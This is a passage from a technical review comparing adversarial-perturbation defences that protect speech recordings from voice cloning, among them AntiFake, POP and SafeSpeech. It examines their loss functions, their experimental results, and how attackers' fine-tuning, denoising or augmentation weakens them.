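where |δ(fₖ)| is the strength of the perturbation in frequency band k. The weight W(fₖ) comes from the equal-loudness contour, a curve of how intense a tone must be at each frequency to sound equally loud. For the penalty to work, W has to be largest where hearing is most sensitive. The paper's formula for the weights does this, although its explanation of them has it the wrong way round. AntiFake also takes the signal-to-noise ratio into account.

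In each of 1,000 iterations, the program computes the segment embeddings with all four encoders, updates the segment weights, combines the identity loss with the audibility terms and changes δ to improve the total. If the test clone still sounds too much like the user, they can continue the optimisation or restart it with adjusted settings.

### Results against zero-shot models

Yu and colleagues first cloned voices from unprotected recordings. They took five short clips from each of 100 speakers and used five systems to generate 24 sentences each from every clip, producing 60,000 clones. They sampled 600 of the clones that sounded like the victim and passed at least one of three speaker verification systems. They then protected the source recordings and repeated the cloning. Between 98.5% and 100% of the new clones failed, depending on the verification system, with little difference between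 the two protection schemes. People rated how different the clones sounded from the victim at 4.85 out of 5 for the threshold scheme and 4.88 for the target scheme.

Under the target scheme, only 13.6% of clones sounded like the target speaker. But when the target and victim were of different genders, 82.4% of clones took on the target's gender. Yu and colleagues suggest that encoders differ less in how they represent gender than in how they represent individual speakers.

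The overall success rates somewhat overstate AntiFake's effectiveness, because the four open systems in the test use encoders that are also in its ensemble. Only ElevenLabs, a commercial service, had an unknown encoder. Tests with fewer encoders give a better idea of how well the protection transfers. The table shows the percentage of clones that failed verification.

| Encoders used by AntiFake | AdaptVC | SV2TTS | YourTTS | TorToiSe | ElevenLabs |
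|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE2E | 4.8 | 100 | 1.2 | 20.6 | 16.8 |
| AdaIN, GE2E | 100 | 99.8 | 3.6 | 36.8 | 88.6 |
| AdaIN, GE2E, H/ASP | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 24.6 | 90.6 |
| AdaIN, GE2E, H/ASP, ViT | 99.4 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 97.7 |

AntiFake protected recordings almost fully against each open system once it included that system's encoder. Without the target's encoder, its protection varied widely. The same three encoders that stopped 90.6% of ElevenLabs clones stopped only 24.6% of those from TorToiSe. Protection can transfer to an unknown system, as it did with ElevenLabs, but it might barely affect an attacker whose encoder is unlike all four of AntiFake's.

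Noise alone doesn't explain AntiFake's success, since perturbations computed on the wrong encoder often left cloning almost intact. Yu and colleagues also report on their code page that random noise with the same distribution was less effective than the optimised perturbation.

The test clips lasted only a few seconds, and the researchers' university, WashU, describes AntiFake as a tool for short clips. Yu and colleagues argue that longer recordings should be no harder to protect, because an encoder's embeddings are the same length for any clip. They also acknowledge that future synthesisers might not use the speaker embeddings that AntiFake targets. Models that continue the prompt clip instead of condensing it into an embedding may already be hard to protect against for this reason.

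### Later zero-shot defences

AntiFake needs a finished recording, so it can't protect someone who is speaking live. *VSMask* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a network that predicts the perturbation for upcoming speech. The network is trained beforehand, so no optimisation has to run while the person talks.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *CloneShield*, compute the loss on the cloned speech instead of the speaker embedding. They also optimise one shared perturbation for a group of clips by different speakers. A change that improves the protection of one clip may weaken that of another, so at each step they choose weights αᵢ, which are non-negative and add up to 1, by solving

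min_α ‖Σᵢ αᵢ∇Lᵢ‖²

where Lᵢ is the loss for clip i. A small step against this weighted sum of gradients lowers every clip's loss, provided that the sum isn't zero. Li and colleagues then refine the perturbation for each clip separately. They keep the protected clip's mel-spectrogram close to the original while keeping the clone far from what the clean clip would have produced.

In tests on three zero-shot systems, speaker similarity to the original was 0.93 for recordings protected by CloneShield and 0.08 for clones made from them. On PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality, the protected recordings scored 3.90 and the clones 1.07. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a defence based on adversarial examples can also ruin the quality of a zero-shot clone, whereas Zhang and colleagues had described earlier defences of this kind as protecting only the speaker's timbre.

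*Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) keeps the attack on the speaker encoder but replaces the audibility penalty with a fixed limit. In Xu's tests against FreeVC, a voice conversion model, increasing the weight of AntiFake's penalty tenfold reduced the share of clones that one verifier rejected from 95% to 3% and raised the PESQ score of the protected recordings from 1.22 to 2.99. A badly chosen weight may therefore leave a user with ruined audio or almost no protection.

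Silence-the-Mimic relies on masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in time and frequency. It divides the recording into small time-frequency cells and estimates how loud a sound in each cell can be before people hear it. After every optimisation step, it cuts the perturbation back to fit this limit. In its strictest form, the method changes only cells that are already inaudible and keeps them inaudible. Xu's experiments also let audible cells change by up to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale, so the mask didn't hide the whole perturbation.

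Xu compared the methods on 500 recordings of 100 speakers. With GPT-SoVITS, an open text-to-speech model, a verifier rejected 95.4% of the clones made from Silence-the-Mimic's recordings and 72.6% of those made from AntiFake's. Silence-the-Mimic needed 80 iterations, while AntiFake ran for its official 1,000. The protected recordings had PESQ scores of 2.54 for Silence-the-Mimic and 2.00 for AntiFake. AntiFake did slightly better with one of the three voice conversion models, where the verifier rejected 67.2% of clones, against 65.6% for Silence-the-Mimic.

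In these tests, the defender had the encoder of the model that the attacker used. Against ElevenLabs, whose encoder was unknown, AntiFake had a higher rejection rate than Silence-the-Mimic (81.8% compared with 71.5%), but its recordings sounded much worse (a PESQ score of 1.22 compared with 2.47). The fixed limit thus gives much better sound, but it protects somewhat less well when the defender doesn't know the attacker's model.

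### When the attacker fine-tunes

Zhang and colleagues say that defences based on adversarial examples can't withstand fine-tuning. Their own experiment supports this for AttackVC but not for AntiFake. They protected one LibriTTS speaker's recordings with each method's released tool and fine-tuned five models on the results, including VITS and two of its relatives, BERT-VITS2 and MB-iSTFT-VITS. Each cell of the table gives the clones' similarity to the speaker (SIM), followed by their word error rate (WER).

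| Model | Clean | Random noise | AttackVC | AntiFake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-VITS2 | 0.604 / 24.0% | 0.472 / 27.7% | 0.525 / 31.1% | 0.254 / 49.0% |
| StyleTTS 2 | 0.587 / 23.5% | 0.466 / 23.6% | 0.419 / 20.4% | 0.214 / 42.9% |
| MB-iSTFT-VITS | 0.668 / 21.3% | 0.489 / 24.7% | 0.527 / 27.4% | 0.234 / 58.4% |
| VITS | 0.652 / 20.2% | 0.449 / 33.3% | 0.638 / 29.9% | 0.221 / 63.6% |
| GlowTTS | 0.466 / 30.7% | 0.311 / 49.7% | 0.289 / 62.6% | 0.090 / 98.4% |

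AttackVC reduced similarity less than random noise did on three of the five models, and on VITS it made almost no difference. AntiFake brought similarity below SafeSpeech's threshold of 0.25 on four models and left it slightly above the threshold on BERT-VITS2. On every model, only SafeSpeech reduced similarity further, so AntiFake outperformed even AdvPoison and SEP, two methods designed to disrupt training.

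The most likely reason is that a fine-tuned model learns to reproduce its training recordings, and AntiFake changes how those recordings sound. AntiFake's protected recordings had a similarity of 0.719 to the originals, compared with 0.974 for AttackVC's. A model fine-tuned on them therefore learns a somewhat different voice. This explanation doesn't depend on the attacker's model having a speaker encoder, so it fits the results for VITS, which has none. BERT-VITS2 may be affected in a second way, because one of its training losses compares embeddings of the generated and real speech.

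The altered voice probably doesn't account for the whole effect. If BERT-VITS2 cloned the altered voice as closely as it clones a clean one, and the cloning errors were unrelated to AntiFake's changes, similarity to the real speaker would be about 0.719 × 0.604, or 0.43. The measured score was 0.254. Noise in the recordings may explain part of the gap, since random noise also lowered similarity. SafeSpeech's recordings stayed closer to the original voice, at 0.859, yet produced less similar clones, so an objective that targets training seems to protect recordings better while changing the voice less.

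SIM may also overstate the protection. It is computed with a speaker encoder, and AntiFake is designed to mislead speaker encoders, including unfamiliar ones. A clone that reproduces traces of the perturbation might score low and still sound like the victim to a person. Human ratings support AntiFake's results in the zero-shot case, but Zhang and colleagues' listening test didn't include clones from models fine-tuned on AntiFake-protected recordings.

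AntiFake does less damage to the clarity of the speech. With BERT-VITS2, the WER rose from 24% to 49%, so a speech recogniser still got roughly half the words right. An attacker might be able to use some of that speech, but couldn't easily impersonate the victim with it if the low similarity scores reflect what people hear. GlowTTS clones were almost unintelligible, but that model was also the most sensitive to random noise.

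*SpeechShield*, a 2026 paper by Liu, Dong and colleagues on protecting recordings against fine-tuning, also reports scores for AntiFake. Its LibriTTS scores match those of Zhang and colleagues after rounding, so they are probably not an independent test. It adds new scores for CMU ARCTIC, another collection of recordings, where similarity ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 across the five models. Zhang and colleagues had measured 0.425 to 0.658 on the same collection for clones of unprotected recordings.

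But Liu and colleagues also ran a pilot test on one LibriTTS speaker, in which BERT-VITS2 clones made from recordings protected with AntiFake had a similarity of 0.524 and a WER of 26.1%, little better than with no protection. The difference from the earlier similarity of 0.254 could come from the speaker or from AntiFake's settings, which mattered a great deal in Xu's tests. AntiFake can evidently reduce similarity after fine-tuning, but these results don't show that it does so reliably.

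Liu and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier methods to noise that leaves the main structure of speech intact. In voiced sounds such as vowels, energy is concentrated at the harmonics, which are multiples of the voice's pitch frequency. SpeechShield adds energy at the harmonics and also tries to fill the gaps between them. To fill the gaps, it raises the spectral flatness, which makes the harmonics stand out less. Spectral flatness is the geometric mean of the strengths at different frequencies divided by their arithmetic mean. Two frequencies with strengths of 9 and 1 have a flatness of 3/5, or 0.6, and equal strengths have a flatness of 1.

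SpeechShield also minimises

L_e = D(x + δ, x̂₂) − D(x, x̂₁)

where D now measures the difference between two pieces of audio, and x̂₁ and x̂₂ are the surrogate's outputs for the clean and protected recordings. This term is low when the surrogate fits the protected recording better than the clean one, which is close to the idea behind error-minimising noise. Averaged over the five models on LibriTTS, SpeechShield reduced similarity to 0.09 and raised the WER to 96.8%, compared with 0.20 and 62.5% for AntiFake. The protected recordings suffered too, with a predicted naturalness score of 2.12, against 3.23 for recordings with random noise.

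## Pivotal Objective Perturbation: lowering the reconstruction loss

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues adapted error-minimising noise to speech synthesis. Their method, Pivotal Objective Perturbation (POP), uses a pretrained text-to-speech model as its surrogate and changes a recording until the surrogate can reproduce it with little error. POP keeps the surrogate's weights fixed and lowers only the reconstruction loss, which it calls the "pivotal objective", whereas the original image method keeps training its surrogate and lowers the model's whole training loss.

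### How POP computes the noise

Repeatedly training a large text-to-speech model would take too long, so Zhang and colleagues, like the makers of HiddenSpeaker, kept only the inner minimisation of the image method:

min_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In a text-to-speech model, the part that matters is the generator g, which takes the waveform, its spectrogram and the transcript:

min_δ L(g(x + δ, spec(x + δ), text), x)

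For L, POP uses the reconstruction loss. It lowers this loss by projected gradient descent over 200 iterations, with ε at 8/255.

As written, the formula compares the output with the clean recording x. For SafeSpeech, Zhang and colleagues replaced x with the protected recording x + δ in the same loss. An attacker has only the protected recording, so fine-tuning will compare the model's output with x + δ. Noise that reduces the distance to x helps the surrogate recover the clean speech, but it doesn't necessarily leave the attacker less to learn. The SafeSpeech version therefore fits the idea of error-minimising noise better.

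Freezing the surrogate may weaken the protection, because POP fits the noise to a single set of weights while the attacker's weights change throughout fine-tuning. The 2024 experiments don't show by how much. Their baseline, error-minimising noise that lowers all the losses together, probably kept the surrogate frozen too, since it took only about 16% longer per recording than POP.

### Why the reconstruction loss

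Zhang and colleagues argue that lowering one loss works better than lowering all of them, because some losses don't respond to changes in the waveform and others don't exist in every model. They go through the five generator losses of VITS:

- POP keeps the reconstruction loss, which responds directly to changes in the waveform and which Zhang and colleagues expect generative text-to-speech models in general to share.
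- Noise can lower the KL loss too, but POP drops it because other models may lack it.
- POP drops the duration loss, which gives the defender no gradient to follow. Zhang and colleagues call it independent of the waveform, although noise could alter the durations that VITS learns from.
- Noise can lower the adversarial loss, but GlowTTS has no such loss.
- GlowTTS also lacks the feature-matching loss, and POP drops it for the same reason.

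GlowTTS is a problem for the reconstruction loss as well. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Glow-TTS*, trained the model to maximise the likelihood of the recording's mel-spectrogram x given the text c:

log P_X(x|c) = log P_Z(z|c) + log |det ∂f⁻¹(x)/∂x|

Here f is the decoder, and z = f⁻¹(x) is the latent variables that the decoder maps to x. The first term is high when z is close to what the text encoder predicts. The second term corrects for how much the decoder stretches or compresses the data. The only other loss is for durations.

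A defender can still measure the distance between GlowTTS's output and the recording, but an attacker who fine-tunes GlowTTS doesn't minimise that distance. GlowTTS's decoder is also invertible, so converting a mel-spectrogram to latent variables and back returns the same spectrogram. The distance is therefore useful to a defender only if the surrogate generates its output from the text.

Zhang and colleagues computed noise from each loss separately for one speaker. Noise from the reconstruction loss protected best, though noise from the adversarial and feature-matching losses also did well. The result for feature matching isn't surprising, because Kim and colleagues describe that loss as a reconstruction loss measured in the hidden layers of the discriminator. The comparison supports choosing the reconstruction loss for VITS. The main reason for leaving out the other losses is the concern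 that their noise would fail against a model that lacks them, but the comparison doesn't show this.

In their later work on SafeSpeech, Zhang and colleagues gave another reason to target only the reconstruction loss. They perturbed ten recordings to try to lower each loss of BERT-VITS2, whose generator has eight. The reconstruction loss fell from 98.8 to 16.7 and had nearly levelled off by the 40th of 100 rounds, while the other losses hardly moved. Zhang and colleagues argue that lowering all the losses together pulls the noise in several directions and slows the search. The reconstruction loss also started highest, so it may dominate the total anyway, which would help explain why noise made to lower only that loss often performed similarly to noise made to lower them all.

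### Results when the defender knows the model

The main experiments used VITS, GlowTTS and MB-iSTFT-VITS, all pretrained on LJSpeech, which contains about 24 hours of recordings of one woman. MB-iSTFT-VITS is a faster version of VITS that generates several frequency bands and combines them into one waveform. According to *Lightweight and High-Fidelity End-to-End Text-to-Speech with Multi-Band Generation* (2022), its reconstruction loss also compares the spectrograms of the separate bands.

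Zhang and colleagues took the 50 LibriTTS speakers whose voices were most similar to the LJSpeech speaker's, and all 18 speakers in CMU ARCTIC, with 300 recordings each. They used 80% of the recordings for fine-tuning and the rest for testing. The defender computed the noise on the same model that the attacker fine-tuned. The table gives the WER of the clones, in percent. GlowTTS produces only mel-spectrograms, so it appears with two vocoders.

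| Recordings and model | Clean | Random noise | All losses | POP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriTTS, MB-iSTFT-VITS | 21.9 | 32.6 | 99.7 | 127.3 |
| LibriTTS, VITS | 27.0 | 41.8 | 116.1 | 105.6 |
| LibriTTS, GlowTTS with WaveGlow | 31.7 | 39.9 | 102.6 | 109.8 |
| LibriTTS, GlowTTS with HiFi-GAN | 31.0 | 36.6 | 98.7 | 100.7 |
| CMU ARCTIC, MB-iSTFT-VITS | 19.0 | 29.1 | 59.3 | 97.7 |
| CMU ARCTIC, VITS | 28.4 | 29.9 | 97.1 | 100.8 |
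| CMU ARCTIC, GlowTTS with WaveGlow | 34.8 | 41.9 | 91.4 | 92.3 |
| CMU ARCTIC, GlowTTS with HiFi-GAN | 33.6 | 39.0 | 88.0 | 84.5 |

Both kinds of optimised noise made the clones far less intelligible than random noise did. POP's clearest advantage is with MB-iSTFT-VITS on CMU ARCTIC, where it raised the WER to 97.7%, compared with 59.3% for noise optimised on all the losses together. Its best-known result is a WER of 127.3% for the same model on LibriTTS, compared with 99.7% for the other noise, but this difference means little because the recogniser has already failed at 99.7%.

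Lowering all the losses gave a higher WER than POP in two of the eight comparisons. One was VITS on LibriTTS, at 116.1% against 105.6%, although POP had the higher MCD there (13.4 against 10.2). The other was GlowTTS with HiFi-GAN on CMU ARCTIC. Across the GlowTTS comparisons, the MCD scores for the two kinds of noise differed by less than 0.12. Choosing a single loss therefore made a large difference for MB-iSTFT-VITS but little for GlowTTS.

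Zhang and colleagues also asked 61 people to rate clones from 0 to 5, using two clips for each method. For MB-iSTFT-VITS on LibriTTS, clones scored 4.50 when made from clean recordings, 3.44 with random noise and 0.18 with POP. VITS clones scored 0.13 with POP. The results for GlowTTS were less clear. With HiFi-GAN on CMU ARCTIC, POP clones scored 1.45 and random-noise clones 1.58, although the recogniser got more than twice as many words wrong on the POP clones. With only two clips per method, an unusual clip could easily cause such a result.

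The 2024 paper doesn't report speaker similarity. Its results therefore concern quality protection more than timbre protection, though MCD reflects timbre to some extent.

### Transfer to other models

To test how well the noise transfers, Zhang and colleagues computed it on MB-iSTFT-VITS and fine-tuned the other two models on the protected recordings. The table again shows WER in percent.

| Attacker's model | LibriTTS, all losses | LibriTTS, POP | CMU ARCTIC, all losses | CMU ARCTIC, POP |
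|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITS | 106.8 | 124.0 | 105.6 | 101.6 |
| GlowTTS with WaveGlow | 74.5 | 81.1 | 74.1 | 68.3 |
| GlowTTS with HiFi-GAN | 64.6 | 75.9 | 72.8 | 66.5 |

The noise worked fully against VITS, which shares most of its design with the surrogate. It was less effective against GlowTTS, but its clones were still much less clear than those from clean recordings.

The main argument for using only the reconstruction loss is that the noise transfers better to other models, but these results support that only on LibriTTS. On CMU ARCTIC, noise made with all the losses gave a higher WER than noise made with the reconstruction loss alone on every model, including GlowTTS, which lacks several of those losses. Evidently, lowering a loss that the attacker's model doesn't have doesn't necessarily make the noise less effective.

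The SafeSpeech experiments provide better evidence for POP's choice. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with BERT-VITS2 as the surrogate and a single LibriTTS speaker. Noise from the reconstruction loss gave a higher WER on all four models: 81.5% versus 72.4% for BERT-VITS2, 73.8% versus 64.4% for MB-iSTFT-VITS, 87.8% versus 64.6% for VITS, and 104.9% versus 95.6% for GlowTTS. This noise also took less than half the time to compute.

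### The fixed patch

For models that train on short fragments, such as VITS and MB-iSTFT-VITS, POP perturbs only one patch at a fixed position, such as the start of the recording. Zhang and colleagues took the idea of a fixed patch from PosCUDA, but they compute the noise with gradients. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearnable data, classes PosCUDA as a shortcut method.

A patch takes less time to compute than noise for a whole recording and is less noticeable. On VITS, the protected recordings had an SNR of 17.9 dB and a PESQ score of 3.55. But an SNR averaged over a whole recording can make a patch seem quieter than it is. Noise that fills one twentieth of a recording has an average power 13 dB lower than the same noise spread throughout, though it is just as loud where it occurs.

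A more serious problem is that Zhang and colleagues assumed in their main experiments that the attacker would train on the same patch. They cropped the recordings at a fixed position both when computing the noise and when fine-tuning. VITS normally picks its fragments at random, so an attacker using the standard training code would usually miss the patch, even without knowing it existed.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random fragments are more realistic, and they tested them on VITS with one speaker's 117 clips. They also tried two other ways of placing the noise. Random-segment perturbation updates the noise at a new position in each iteration. Entire-segment perturbation optimises the noise for the whole recording. The table shows the clones' WER in percent.

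| Protection | Attacker trains on the fixed patch | Attacker trains on random fragments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 26.6 |
| All losses, fixed patch | 97.0 | 57.0 |
| POP, fixed patch | 109.6 | 63.0 |
| POP, random segments | 74.5 | 61.4 |
| POP, entire recording | 84.7 | 89.9 |

With random fragments, the WER for the ordinary version of POP dropped from 109.6% to 63.0%. Covering the whole recording raised it to 89.9% but took nearly four times as long to compute. Random-segment perturbation didn't improve on the fixed patch in WER, but its clones had an MCD of 10.1, close to the 10.3 for entire-segment perturbation and well above the 7.7 for the fixed patch. Zhang and colleagues note that the updates in random-segment perturbation vary greatly from one iteration to the next.

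If a speaker expects an attacker to use VITS in the usual way, 89.9% is a better guide to POP's strength than 127.3%. The speaker also has to accept noise throughout the recording, so the patch's SNR and PESQ scores don't apply.

SafeSpeech, by Zhang and colleagues, tested a compromise called Patch-To-All, which computes error-minimising noise on a fragment and applies it to the whole recording. With BERT-VITS2 as the surrogate, VITS clones made from recordings protected this way had a WER of 72.3% and a SIM of 0.240, just below the threshold of 0.25 for a successful clone.

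### Denoising and augmentation

An attacker who hears noise in the recordings may try to remove it. Zhang and colleagues tested spectral gating, which estimates a noise threshold for each frequency band and suppresses sound below it. With the same 117 clips and VITS, spectral gating reduced the WER of the clones from 109.6% to 83.4% and the MCD from 10.8 to 8.7. Gating removed the audible background noise, but the WER remained far above the 25.7% for clones made from clean recordings.

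They then tried 13 ways of altering the protected recordings before fine-tuning. These included lowering the sampling rate and raising it again, reducing the audio to 8 bits, muting 10–15% of it, shifting its pitch, compressing it as MP3 and filtering out high or low frequencies. Combining several alterations helped the attacker most, giving a WER of 88.0%, followed by filtering out high frequencies, at 90.3%. For the other 11, the WER was between 97.9% and 109.9%.

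The low-pass filter weakened the protection more than is apparent from its WER. It reduced MCD to 7.3, about two thirds of the way back to the value for clean recordings, so the clones sounded considerably more like the speaker's recordings, even though the recogniser still got most of the words wrong. The paper gives no results for clean recordings altered in the same ways, so some of the remaining errors may come from the alterations themselves. For example, muting parts of a recording could make it worse for training even without protection.

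These tests all start from the WER of 109.6% that POP achieved when the attacker trained on the fixed patch, so they don't show how well POP resists an attacker who uses random fragments and also denoises the recordings. In *RVCBench* (2026), a voice-cloning benchmark that includes POP among its defences, the attacker runs a speech denoiser before cloning.

### What the fine-tuned model learns

Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of the noise differently in their two papers. In 2024, they wrote that a model trained on protected recordings learns more about the noise. In the SafeSpeech paper, they wrote that error-minimising noise leaves the model with "nothing" to learn. These explanations lead to different expectations of how the clones should sound.

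If the model had nothing to learn, its weights would stay the same and it would keep speaking clearly in its old voice. Its speech should also stay clear if the noise only reduces what it learns. For example, suppose one value in the mel-spectrogram is 5 in the speaker's recording and 3 in the model's output, so the loss is 2. If the defender changes the recording's value to 3.5, the loss falls to 0.5. The slope of the loss is unchanged, so training still moves the output, but only to 3.5, which is closer to the old voice than to the speaker's.

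The listeners in the 2024 study, however, gave the VITS clones scores close to 0, and Zhang and colleagues describe the clones as almost entirely noise. Fine-tuning seems to have changed the models a great deal.

This argument assumes that the models could produce clear speech before fine-tuning, which isn't always true. When Zhang and colleagues ran BERT-VITS2 without fine-tuning it on the speaker, its output had a WER of 100% and a SIM of 0.049. They explain that the released weights didn't fully fit a single-speaker model, so only part of them would load. A BERT-VITS2 model set up this way could produce noise after fine-tuning because it had learned nothing.

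The main POP experiments may have a similar problem, because they started from weights pretrained on one speaker and fine-tuned the models on many. Kim and colleagues added layers to the multi-speaker version of VITS to represent the speaker's identity, and weights from a single-speaker model wouldn't include them. The test with 117 clips is better evidence because a single-speaker model doesn't need those layers, and its clones still had a WER of 109.6%. Testing the same model before fine-tuning would have settled the question, but the 2024 paper doesn't include that test.

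The experiment with random fragments also suggests that the noise does active harm. Clones from the protected recordings had a WER of 63.0%, compared with 26.6% for clones from clean recordings. The 117 clips average about 8.2 seconds, and VITS trains its decoder on fragments of about 0.37 seconds. If the patch at the start is as long as a fragment, only about one random fragment in 20 overlaps it. If the patch were merely useless for training, the other 19 should have been enough to make the clones nearly as clear as those from clean recordings. The patch may have such a large effect partly because VITS selects fragments only for the decoder, so its encoders still process the patch at every step.

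The noise could reach the clone through VITS training. The posterior encoder turns the noisy recording into latent variables, and the decoder learns to turn those back into noisy sound. The KL loss trains the text side of the model to predict the same latent variables. When the attacker enters a sentence, the text side supplies latent variables that the decoder has learned to turn into noise.

Random noise also enters the model this way but does much less damage, with a WER of 41.8% for VITS on LibriTTS. This is likely because random noise has no pattern for the model to reproduce, so the clone picks up only a faint background hiss. POP chooses noise that the surrogate can reproduce with a small error, and such noise is probably easier to learn.

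This agrees with the shortcut explanation for image classifiers, which *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) and *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) also support.

Gokul and Dubnov tested whether a classifier had learned their blur. Their test could be adapted to speech synthesis by using the posterior encoder and decoder of a VITS model fine-tuned on protected recordings. If the model has learned the noise, it should reconstruct new recordings more accurately when they carry similar noise than when they are clean. Neither POP nor SafeSpeech includes such a test.

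If models learn the noise, attackers may be able to stop them by controlling which parts of the model change. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) recovered accuracy on protected images by adjusting the learning rate of each layer, because the early layers were especially likely to get stuck on the noise. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) found that image protection fails when the attacker starts from a pretrained model and freezes its early layers. These layers respond mainly to the low frequencies of natural images and filter out most of the noise, which lies at higher frequencies.

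Voice cloners can already do something comparable by training an adapter and leaving the original weights frozen. Zhang and colleagues didn't test POP against adapters. Speech models may behave differently from image classifiers, but the low-pass filter reduced MCD, which suggests that much of POP's noise also lies at high frequencies.

The noise doesn't completely stop the model from learning the speech either. Before fine-tuning, the partly loaded BERT-VITS2 had a WER of 100% and an MCD of 14.9. Fine-tuning on recordings whose noise lowered only the reconstruction loss reduced these to 81.5% and 10.7. When Zhang and colleagues listened closely to clones made this way, they could still hear faint pronunciation over fairly quiet background noise. SafeSpeech adds a term to the objective to drown out this pronunciation.

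## SafeSpeech: steering the fine-tuned model towards noise

SafeSpeech is meant to remove the faint pronunciation that survived in those clones. Zhang and colleagues, a group made up of all seven POP authors and two others, presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. It keeps POP's frozen surrogate and reconstruction loss, but also optimises the perturbation to make the surrogate's output resemble random noise. An optional part of the objective makes the perturbation less audible.

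### Three conditions for the loss

Zhang and colleagues set three conditions for the loss that a defender optimises. A perturbation must be able to lower it, text-to-speech models of different designs must share it, and it must be easy to lower, which they take to mean that it falls quickly or carries a lot of information. They apply these conditions to BERT-VITS2, whose generator has the five losses of VITS and three more. One comes from a duration discriminator, another compares speaker embeddings of the generated and real speech, and the last belongs to an encoder. These three losses fail the second condition because VITS lacks them.

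The convergence test is the evidence for the condition that the loss be easy to lower. Only the reconstruction loss fell much, from 98.8 to 16.7. This shows that a perturbation can lower the loss, but not that lowering it protects speakers. The fine-tuning comparison with noise from all eight losses is better evidence of protection.

SafeSpeech writes the loss as

L_mel = ‖x′_mel − x̂_mel‖₁, with x′ = x + δ

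where x̂ is the surrogate's output. The target is the protected recording x′, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the clean recording x for POP. This small change matters more once the objective also contains noise.

### Pulling the output towards noise

The new part of the objective compares the surrogate's output with z, a sample of Gaussian noise, which sounds like a steady hiss:

L_noise = D_KL(x̂_mel, z_mel) + ‖x̂_mel − z_mel‖₁

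Zhang and colleagues call the combined objective Speech PErturbative Concealment, or SPEC:

L_SPEC = L_mel + β·L_noise, with β = 10

The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is Σ P·log(P/Q). Suppose that four frequency bands of the output hold 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of its energy, while the noise has 25% in each. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.25) + 3 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25), or about 0.45. If the perturbation flattens the output to 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, the divergence falls to about 0.05. A mel-spectrogram is not a distribution, so this calculation makes sense only after scaling the values to add up to 1, which the formula leaves out. Scaling removes any difference in overall loudness, but the ℓ1 distance, a plain sum of absolute differences, still reflects it.

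Zhang and colleagues chose the KL divergence partly because it is asymmetric. In their ordering of its arguments, the output's energy sets the weights, so the strongest peaks in the output count most. In voiced speech, those peaks are the harmonics.

SPEC combines two terms that favour different outputs. L_mel is low when the output matches the protected recording, which is still mostly speech, and L_noise is low when the output matches noise. Suppose one mel-spectrogram value is 5 in the protected recording and 1 in the noise. Without the KL term, the loss for an output x̂ is |x̂ − 5| + 10·|x̂ − 1|, which is 40 at x̂ = 5, 22 at x̂ = 3 and 4 at x̂ = 1. With β at 10, minimising the loss therefore moves the output towards the noise wherever the perturbation can change it.

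L_mel still matters because the perturbation can change both of the things it compares, the protected recording and the surrogate's output. Once the output is close to noise, the only way to lower L_mel further is to move the protected recording towards that output, as far as the radius allows. POP's version of the loss would rule this out because it uses the clean recording, which never changes. Zhang and colleagues don't say so, but their formula implies that both the recording and the surrogate's output drift towards noise.

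It also makes SPEC different from error-minimising noise, which was supposed to leave the model with almost no error to correct. If SPEC makes the surrogate produce noise from a recording that still contains speech, an attacker's model that starts from the same weights has a large error to correct. Zhang and colleagues say they want the model to learn the perturbation instead of the speech, which is closer to the shortcut explanation than to the vanishing-gradient one.

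### Keeping the perturbation quiet

The full SafeSpeech objective adds a penalty for audible changes:

L = L_SPEC + α·(L_stoi + L_stft), with α = 0.05

Short-time objective intelligibility (STOI) is an automatic score between 0 and 1. It measures how closely changes in loudness in the protected recording match those in the clean one over short stretches of time. A higher score means clearer speech, so L_stoi has to fall as the score rises.

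The other part is a distance between two spectrograms:

L_stft = ‖STFT(x + δ) − STFT(x)‖₂

STFT is the short-time Fourier transform, which cuts a sound into short overlapping pieces and measures the frequencies in each. Because the transform is linear, the speech cancels out of STFT(x + δ) − STFT(x), leaving STFT(δ). The term is therefore close to a measure of the perturbation's total energy, and it penalizes a hiss under a loud vowel, which listeners may miss, as much as the same hiss in a pause. AntiFake's penalty depends on how sensitive hearing is at each frequency, and Silence-the-Mimic also accounts for the surrounding speech.

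### The algorithm, and a flaw in its printed form

The procedure that Zhang and colleagues print has six steps:

1. Choose random starting values for δ within the radius and add them to the recording.
2. Give the surrogate the spectrogram of the protected recording, the transcript and any other inputs it needs, and collect its output.
3. Compute L_mel from the output and the protected recording, and L_noise from the output and z, which stays the same in every round.
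4. If the user has switched on the perceptual option, add the penalty for audible changes.
5. Work out the gradient, set δ ← clamp(−sign(∇L), −ε, ε), and add the new δ to the original recording.
6. After the chosen number of rounds, evaluate the protection. If it is too weak, change the number of rounds or the radius and start again.

Step 5 uses the update without a step size, which sets practically every sample of δ to +ε or −ε. Because this update discards the previous δ, it can also fail to converge. Suppose the best value for one sample is 0.01 and ε is 0.031. The update jumps from −0.031 to 0.031 and then back. Ordinary projected gradient descent would approach 0.01 in small steps.

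The published results suggest that the actual program used a more sensible update than the printed one. If every sample sits at the edge of the radius, the perturbation has the same power whatever the objective, so no value of α can make it quieter. But when Zhang and colleagues raised α to 0.05, the SNR rose from 16.0 to 17.8 dB, which means the perturbation lost about a third of its power. The printed update can't produce that change, but an update that accumulates smaller steps can, and Zhang and colleagues name projected gradient descent as the optimiser for POP. Anyone who reimplements SafeSpeech from the printed algorithm will probably get a louder perturbation than the one in the experiments.

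### Results with one speaker

In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues computed the perturbation on BERT-VITS2, then fine-tuned five models, including BERT-VITS2, on the protected recordings. The BERT-VITS2 results show how well the protection works when the defender guesses the attacker's model correctly, and the results for the other four models show whether it transfers.

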